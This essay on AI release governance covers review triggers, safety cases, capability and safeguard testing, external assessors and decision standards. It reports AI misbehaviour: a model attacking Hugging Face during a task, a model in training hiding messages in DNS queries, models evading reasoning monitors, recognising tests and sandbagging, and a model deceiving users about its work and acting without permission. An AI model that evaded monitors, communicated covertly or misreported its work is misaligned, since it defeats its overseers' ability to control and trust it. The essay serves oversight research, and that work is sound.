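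The starting point must be the last *full* review. If a light check also reset the count, a developer that tested every update automatically would never accumulate enough change to need anything more. The same problem arises when changes differ in kind. An update might add half as much compute again, a web browser and a slightly looser refusal policy, with each change too small to trip its own trigger. Together they could give many more people a more capable model that can act on the internet. A clause that dealt with both problems might read:

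> The developer must obtain a full review before release if the model has at least four times the effective compute of its last fully reviewed ancestor, or if the combined changes since that ancestor's review could undermine that review's conclusions.

Staff can check the first half against a number. The second half requires judgement, but it covers changes that measuring compute would not detect.

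### When a variant can rely on its parent's evidence

Developers often release several versions of one model, such as a large one and a cheaper, faster one, and testing each from the beginning would repeat a lot of work. Under the Code of Practice, developers need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that "are still appropriate", and they face lighter requirements for models that are as safe as one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

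That shortcut combines two inferences. The first is that if the largest model cannot help someone make a weapon, a smaller model trained in the same way probably cannot either. The second is that if the safeguards hold on the largest model, they should hold on the smaller one. The second is riskier, because a smaller model may be easier to trick. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* bases a finding of similarity partly on comparable benchmark performance, which is better evidence of what a model can do than of whether its safeguards hold. The same finding can also exempt the model from outside evaluation, so a developer that wrongly judges two models to be similar may lose the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

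Retraining makes both inferences less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after GPT-6 Astra, is an example. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the system card, OpenAI's published account of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its operators intend. But they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI changed how they handled high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Sol did not meet that threshold.

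A body that had relied on the parent model's evidence would have been roughly right about most of the alignment results, but it would have missed the weaker refusals and the new threshold. It also could not have assumed that two sibling models released together belonged at the same level.

A variant's test score can mislead even when it matches its parent's. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its parent of recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI explained in *How we measure alignment* that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The commentator thezvi concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, since a model that recognises more tests can more easily behave well only during them. OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. The company was surprised to find that models that often reason about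 what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in practice. Old tests therefore remain useful for comparing a variant with its parent, but a matching score is not enough to extend the parent's approval to the variant.

How much evidence carries over also depends on where a safeguard operates. Checks on customers' identities work the same way whichever model those customers use. A refusal that a model learned in training may weaken when the developer retrains the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's use of activation classifiers, which are programs that monitor a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Retraining can alter that activity, so the developer should test the classifier again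 even if its code is the same.

Reviewers can make later disputes easier to settle by recording what would invalidate their approval. OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts a model's risks, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For instance, if the approval depended on the model having no internet access, staff who later want to add a browser know they need a new review.

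### What a gate at public release cannot cover

If a review is required only before public release, it can miss harm that a model does earlier, however well the rules define a changed model. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, The Free Press Journal reported, and it attacked the company while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Even a board that could veto any launch would have had no vote on that model before the attack.

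OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. California later alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is right, the danger before release is recurring.

OpenAI's immediate response based its controls on a model's capability and the activity involved, without reference to a launch. Help Net Security reported that the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". After its preliminary finding about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

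OpenAI's staged scheme of 18 November 2026 includes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. The protections differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, it has to protect against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale.

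Before employees use a model, reviewers need to know whether it will stay within its limits when it has access to the company's systems. Before the public uses it, they also need to know whether its safeguards will withstand people trying to defeat them.

This arrangement makes review happen earlier, but a review at the end of a stage cannot prevent harm during that stage. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, which is part of the research stage. Another incident at this stage occurred in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reported that a monitoring model detected this and that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October.

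OpenAI now also has controls at the research stage. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026), any research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out steps on its own, needs an approved safety justification, a step towards the safety cases for training that OpenAI proposed in September. A central system called Control Room can stop such a job within 35 seconds. A board could not decide on every research job, but it could approve the conditions for these jobs and vote before a model is first deployed internally.

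### Too many reviews or too few

A low trigger catches more dangerous changes but also sends more harmless ones to the board. Compute triggers add few reviews. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a review at every doubling would mean only six reviews, and a review at every quadrupling would mean three. Most reviews come from triggers based on events, since a developer may add tools, customers and small fixes every week. If each of these went to the board, staff would learn to describe changes in ways that avoided a review.

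Strict controls before release also slow useful work. Help Net Security reported that the security standards OpenAI adopted after the July incident caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Many jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests the controls had delayed some of that work too.

A high trigger for review saves the reviewing body time but leaves more decisions to the people who want to launch. An unnecessary review usually takes days or weeks, whereas a missed one may let a dangerous model reach the public. This favours a low trigger for checks that take little effort and a higher one for review by the full body, as in the European Code's two levels.

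Triage puts this into practice. Staff first record every change and run automated tests. Someone outside the team that wants to launch then compares the results with the last full review and chooses a route. On the fast route, a few safety staff confirm that the old evidence still applies. On the full route, the body receives new evidence and makes a new decision. The triggers could lead to these routes as follows:

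| Change | Fast review is enough if | Full review is necessary if |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It is a smaller sibling of a reviewed model, and tests confirm that the safeguards hold | It begins a new generation or may have reached a new capability threshold |
| More training compute | The total rise since the last full review is below the trigger | The total rise reaches the trigger |
| Higher measured capability | Every score stays below its preset warning level | A score reaches that level, or the testers doubt a low score |
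| Elapsed time | New tests and reports from users support the old conclusions | Users have found ways to get much more out of the model |
| New tools or access | The earlier review covered the same tools and kinds of user | The model can act in untested ways, or the public replaces trusted testers |
| Weaker safeguards | The change affects only harmless requests | The approval depended on the safeguard |

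The testers' doubts matter because a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose and so qualify for the fast route. When staff cannot tell which route applies, the case should go to the full body. OpenAI already does something similar, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

A fast route for small changes is different from a fast route for emergencies. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* provided for the advisory group to handle urgent cases quickly. Those cases need speed because the danger may be large, but they should still reach the people with the power to stop the model.

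The body can check whether the sorting works by giving a full review to a random sample of the changes that took the fast route. If these reviews find serious problems, the trigger is too high or the staff are applying it badly. If full reviews of routine updates almost never alter a decision, the body can raise the trigger and spend its time on harder cases.

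## What evidence the reviewers receive

A full review of a new frontier model begins with a file of documents. It should contain the results of capability and safeguard tests, a history of incidents, the safety case that brings this evidence together, reports from external assessors (organisations outside the developer that test the model or check its safety claims) and any objections from staff. The developer's employees write most of these documents, so the review body needs to know who wrote each one and what its author could have missed or left out.

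### Capability tests

The developer's evaluation staff run capability tests to measure what a model can do. OpenAI concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Its April 2025 framework limited these areas to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI put other dangers, such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance), in a research category while it worked on tests for them. A file may therefore contain no bad news about those dangers because nobody had a good test for them.

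Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers any request, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a model to biology experts to assess ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts tested their own weapon scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice.

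A high score is strong evidence of danger because it shows what the model can do, such as break into a hardened browser, while a low score shows only that the model failed under the testers' conditions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out the steps that lead from low scores to the conclusion that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm. For each one, it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require the same skills, and decides which tools and how many attempts to give the model. The scores support the conclusion only once these steps are done. A reviewer can challenge any of them, for example by naming an attack missing from the list or a tool that real attackers would have.

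OpenAI's newest proposal for measuring capability is much more general. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that the company wanted to base shared capability limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

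OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Even with a verified figure, a review body would learn only that a model had become more capable in general. The reviewers would still need the specific tests to learn whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

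### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests measure how well the protections work. The staff who built a protection may test it, or colleagues may attack it (red-teaming). OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

These tests can show whether a known attack still works, but they cannot rule out that someone will find a new one once the model is public.

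Developers respond to this problem with several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Extra layers help less when they fail on the same requests. Suppose that refusals miss 8.5% of harmful cyber requests, as in OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, and that a classifier misses 10%, a figure invented for this example. If the misses are unrelated, both layers fail on 0.085 × 0.10, or 0.85%, of the requests. If every prompt that gets past the refusals also gets past the classifier, both fail on 8.5%. Reviewers can't tell which case is closer to the truth from separate scores for each layer, so the file should include a test of the classifier on the prompts that got past the refusals.

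A developer that relies on monitoring also has to show that its monitors can understand the model. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it during training and before deployment. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so a monitor's success with one generation is only weak evidence that it will work with the next.

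Alignment tests belong in this part of the file when the developer counts the model's own good behaviour as a safeguard. Their results can determine whether a model is released. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the model with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

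### Why test results may overstate safety

A model may score low on a capability test because testers made too little effort to draw the capability out, a process they call elicitation. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores, and concluded that capability testing before deployment was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

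The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 2% success rate, testers who make 10 attempts have an 18% chance of seeing the model succeed, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance. The testers could therefore truthfully report that the model failed every time, even though an attacker could rely on it to succeed given enough attempts.

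Better elicitation takes money and expertise. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its training process in response. It also published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions. A review body can learn more from such a record than from a final score, because the record shows how hard the testers tried and where informed critics thought they should have tried harder.

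Results can also look too good because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would elsewhere. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

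A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *b* of the tests it takes to be real and never in the tests it recognises. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, testers will observe misbehaviour at the rate *b*(1 − *r*). With *b* at 5%, the observed rate is 2.5% when the model recognises half the tests and 1% when it recognises four-fifths. The second rate is less than half the first, although the model would behave the same outside the tests in both cases.

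Reviewers could correct the score by dividing it by 1 − *r*, but they rarely know *r*. Testers usually estimate it from the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. The estimate of *r* would then be too low, and the correction too small. Reviewers therefore cannot easily correct the alignment scores of GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

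Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites a related result from joint work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Such a model might do well in safety tests because it has learned to do whatever seems likely to score well. Its results would then be a poor guide to how it behaves when it doesn't appear to be graded.

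The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would have developers set "blocking thresholds" and track whether models recognise tests. A review body could adopt the same idea and refuse to rely on an alignment score once test recognition passes a set level. It would then have to look for evidence from outside the tests.

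### Incident history

Some of that evidence comes from the record of what models have done in training, internal deployment and public use. Security and safety staff usually write this record after an investigation. It can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But a new model has little history, so the record may consist mainly of its predecessors' incidents and a few weeks of use by employees.

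A short list of incidents can mean that the model behaved well or that nobody was monitoring it. To tell the difference, reviewers need to know how much of the model's activity staff monitored, how many alerts they received and how many they investigated. Reviewers also need to know whether the model or the test caused each incident. For example, ITPro identified Irregular, an outside testing firm, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

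Even a prominent investigation can be hurried. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Because the investigators disclosed this weakness, readers can discount their conclusions accordingly.

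The Indian Express describes several of OpenAI's September guidelines that would improve the record. Developers would store transcripts of agents' activity in a form that neither an agent nor a careless employee could alter, such as write-once storage. They would also tune live monitors to catch nearly all misaligned actions. A serious alert would go to a person on call and automatically pause the run. Monitors tuned this way also raise more false alarms, so a rise in alerts after a developer installs them wouldn't by itself mean that its models had become more dangerous.

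### The safety case

The safety case is an argument based on the tests and the incident record. The developer's safety staff normally write it, using the evaluators' results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's conclusion to "a given context", which matters because deployment can be partial. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) counts both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain tasks as deployment, and treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

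Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

- inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe;
- control: the model might be able to cause one, but the measures around it would prevent it;
- trustworthiness: the model could cause one despite those measures, but it behaves as intended;
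- deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

As models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, which is the easiest safety argument to test. OpenAI could not have used this argument for Astra in cybersecurity after finding that the model met the Critical threshold. It had to argue from the safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are harder to test because the tests are more likely to miss unknown attacks or be recognised as tests by the model.

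In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It grouped its guidelines under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical guidelines cover monitoring, record-keeping and how misbehaviour arises. The Indian Express reported that they call for developers to clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to conceal its intentions from the monitors that read its reasoning.

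These guidelines do not cover deployment. A body deciding on a release could reuse some of the evidence, such as the records of test recognition and incidents, but not the conclusion. The case for continued training rests largely on the developer's ability to contain the model, and a release ends that containment. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a new process.

### A short safety case for a release

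The following case is for an imaginary model that can carry out serious cyberattacks when its safeguards are off. Its top claim is:

> For the next six months, the developer can offer this model to verified business customers, on its own servers and with its current safeguards, without an unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack.

Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
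|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot get decisive help with an attack | Expert red-teaming of refusals; classifier tests on the prompts that got past them; checks on customers' identities | One jailbreak works for most harmful requests; the layers fail on the same prompts; criminals can easily take over customers' accounts |
| The model will not start an attack on its own while doing ordinary work | Alignment tests, with the rate of test recognition; monitored use by employees; the incident record | The model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test; customers will give it tools that employees never did |
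| If either protection fails, staff can stop the attack before it does severe harm | Drills in which testers stage an attack; measured response times; a trial of the shutdown procedure | The model can hide its actions from the monitors; an attack can finish before staff respond |

The argument connecting the three sub-claims is that a severe attack through this model would have to begin with either a customer or the model itself. If the first two sub-claims are true, neither kind of attack is likely, and if the third is true, the harm would be limited even if one happened.

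Writing the argument out like this exposes a gap. Someone could steal the model's weights and run it without any safeguards, and none of the three sub-claims would help. The top claim depends on the model staying on the developer's servers. The author needs to add a fourth sub-claim about security or state the assumption, so that the body can decide whether to accept it. A reader of separate test reports could easily miss this gap, because every report might be accurate without covering theft.

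The doubts also have different consequences. If testers find a jailbreak that works for most harmful requests, the first sub-claim fails even if the model's alignment scores are good. If staff respond too slowly to alerts, the developer might keep the top claim by narrowing it, for instance by admitting only as many customers as its staff can monitor. The body's standard of sufficiency determines how much doubt it may tolerate.

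### Why safety cases can fail

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. For example, whoever wrote the case above might cite three quiet months of internal use under the second sub-claim without asking what the monitors could have missed.

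In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, completed not long before, should have identified the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had let the safety case become a paperwork exercise. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because its predecessors caused no disaster.

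One reply from defenders of safety cases is to commission a written counter-case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators ask a third party for a "risk case", which argues that the system's risks are unacceptable. This gives someone a reason to look for evidence that the safety case's author would rather not find. But the writer of the counter-case needs the same data and enough time, and may hold back if they report to the executive in charge of the launch.

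Another reply is to list the doubts, as the table above does, and note who examined each one and what they found. A reader can then see which doubts remain open. But authors choose the list, and may fill it with doubts they already know how to answer.

An outsider can address both weaknesses by writing the counter-case or adding to the list. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for failing to do that job properly. This suggests that outside review helps little unless the reviewer has the access, time and willingness to find fault. These replies weaken Leveson's objection but do not remove it, because the developer still decides what most of the evidence will be.

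### External assessors' reports

In 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment. Some organisations run their own tests, some review the company's methods, and individual experts try the model on problems from their fields. These assessors can catch mistakes that the developer's staff share, and they have less reason to want the model released. But they can usually assess only what the developer chooses to show them.

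The developer may also control what outside assessors publish. OpenAI's sample contracts from 2025 required its written approval before any publication and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors whatever they found, and some declined the money. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessment in September 2026, one of which was time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay protects users if the finding is a working jailbreak, but it shouldn't hold up the report to the review body, which needs the finding before it decides.

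On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines the terms thezvi quotes from the announcement with those the assessors and news outlets reported.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Limits on its report |
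|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI may redact confidential material; what employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
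| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI may redact non-public material; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

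Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that will give OpenAI's directors evidence that management has not edited. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. However, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and it takes no payment from OpenAI for the work. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

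Critics measured the programme against Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that these conversations matter because employees show assessors their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

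The scope of the work also drew objections. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR had wanted independent researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

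OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

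How much these limits matter depends on the claim under review. An assessor can test a model's resistance to jailbreaks without reading Slack, but it needs internal messages and free conversations with staff to judge whether anyone ignored a warning or dropped an awkward test. OpenAI's programme is therefore better suited to checking the technical parts of a safety case than the conduct of the people who wrote it.

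Timing also limits what a release body can expect from an embedded assessment. Apollo's work takes four months, while OpenAI was preparing to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. Such an assessment may end after the models it examined have been released or replaced, so its findings will often apply more to the developer's methods than to the release under review. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in release decisions.

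### Staff dissent

Employees who disagree with a release can supply information that an assessor on a short visit is likely to miss. They may know that colleagues cut a test short, that a result changed between drafts or that a deadline arrived before the evidence was ready. The body can use their objections to decide what to examine, but an objection does not prove that a model is unsafe, since the employee may see only part of the work or may accept less risk than the developer's policy allows.

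Late dissent is of little use for a release decision. In July 2024, when the public had been using GPT-4o for two months, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the model's safety tests to meet a May launch date, according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. One said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners", but recognised that the process had been stressful for staff.

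Employees also need to believe they can object safely. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. thezvi argued that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking to assessors, whether or not they were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Another, Tomek Korbak, called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Both are in a dispute with OpenAI, but Korbak had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators and knew how such access worked in practice.

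Anthropic's directors receive internal feedback only after the two officers have decided. A body that decides on releases would do better to collect objections itself before it decides, and let staff withhold their names from management. It should directly ask the people who ran the tests, because a lack of objections means little if nobody asked for them. Objections are most useful when employees identify the sub-claim they dispute, the evidence against it and the further test that would settle the matter.

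## How much evidence is enough

Once the file is complete, the review body has to judge whether the evidence meets the standard of sufficiency, which is how strong the evidence must be before the body may approve release. Developers usually express this standard with a word such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently", so two careful reviewers can apply the same standard to the same file and reach opposite conclusions. A numerical standard would reduce the disagreement, but tests of a frontier model can rarely show that a risk is very small.

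### The standards on offer

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff list the ways a release could lead to such harm and match safeguards to each. For every safeguard, they choose a measurement and a score it must reach. A reviewer can therefore object that a route to harm has no safeguard, or that a safeguard missed its score. It is harder to argue that the required scores are too low, because OpenAI does not say how much risk may remain. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

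OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 requires residual risk to be "within acceptable levels" after allowing for safety margins. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, which repeats the older phrase. But this framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A reviewer who foresees an attack that kills 200 people could therefore object to a release under this framework, even though the attack might not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

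Anthropic's May 2025 policy referred to acceptable levels of risk but relied on what Semafor called a "binary trigger", so a missing safeguard was enough reason to refuse release. Since February 2026, a reviewer who wants to refuse has had to argue that the benefits do not justify the risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires the safety case to show that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A reviewer there can refuse release because the argument is inadequate, even if the model might turn out to be safe.

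The European Code of Practice also makes release depend on acceptable risk, but developers must define measurable risk tiers beforehand and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers bypass. A reviewer can therefore refuse a model that is below a tier but too close to it. Google has used a similar margin. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in March 2025, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards because a later revision might reach the capability threshold itself.

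A numerical risk threshold is more direct. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A reviewer could refuse any model whose estimated risk exceeded the limit. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

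The August 2025 edition of METR's template includes a capability threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can measure that success rate, but someone still has to judge how much risk it implies.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, and that one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

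Suppose an extra monitor would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.02% to 0.01%. The expected saving is 0.0001 × $200 billion, or $20 million. Under ALARP, a developer would have to install the monitor if it cost $10 million, and might still have to at $50 million, because a cost can exceed the saving without being grossly disproportionate. A reviewer applying ALARP can therefore refuse a model whose risk is already tolerable if it lacks a worthwhile safeguard. Inspectors in older industries can start from established good practice, but frontier AI has much less of it, so developers and reviewers would have more to argue about.

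| Standard | A reviewer can refuse because | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "sufficiently minimize" | A route to harm has no safeguard, or a safeguard misses its score | How much risk may remain |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The benefits do not justify the risks | How to weigh one against the other |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The safety case is inadequate | What level of risk is acceptable |
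| European Code of Practice | The risk is unacceptable, or the safety margin is too thin | How large the margin must be |
| Numerical risk threshold | The estimated risk exceeds the limit | Whether anyone can estimate the risk reliably |
| ALARP | The developer left out a safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | What counts as good practice for a new technology |

### A decision rule

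A body that wants to set a numerical limit can derive one from the costs of its two possible mistakes, false approval and false refusal. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model that is safe, *L* the loss from releasing one that is unsafe, and *p* the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is unsafe. If refusing the model counts as zero, the expected value of releasing it is:

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

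Release is worthwhile only if this is positive, which means that *B* must be greater than *p*(*B* + *L*). The body should therefore approve only if:

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If an unsafe release would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the expected good of releasing the model outweighs the expected harm only when the probability that the release is unsafe is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

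The same reasoning shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the reviewers think a model of this kind has a 5% chance of being unsafe before they see any tests. The odds that it is safe are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. To reduce the chance that it is unsafe to 1%, those odds must rise to at least 99 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely that evidence is from a safe model to how likely it is from an unsafe one. The evidence must therefore be at least 99/19, or about 5.2, times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

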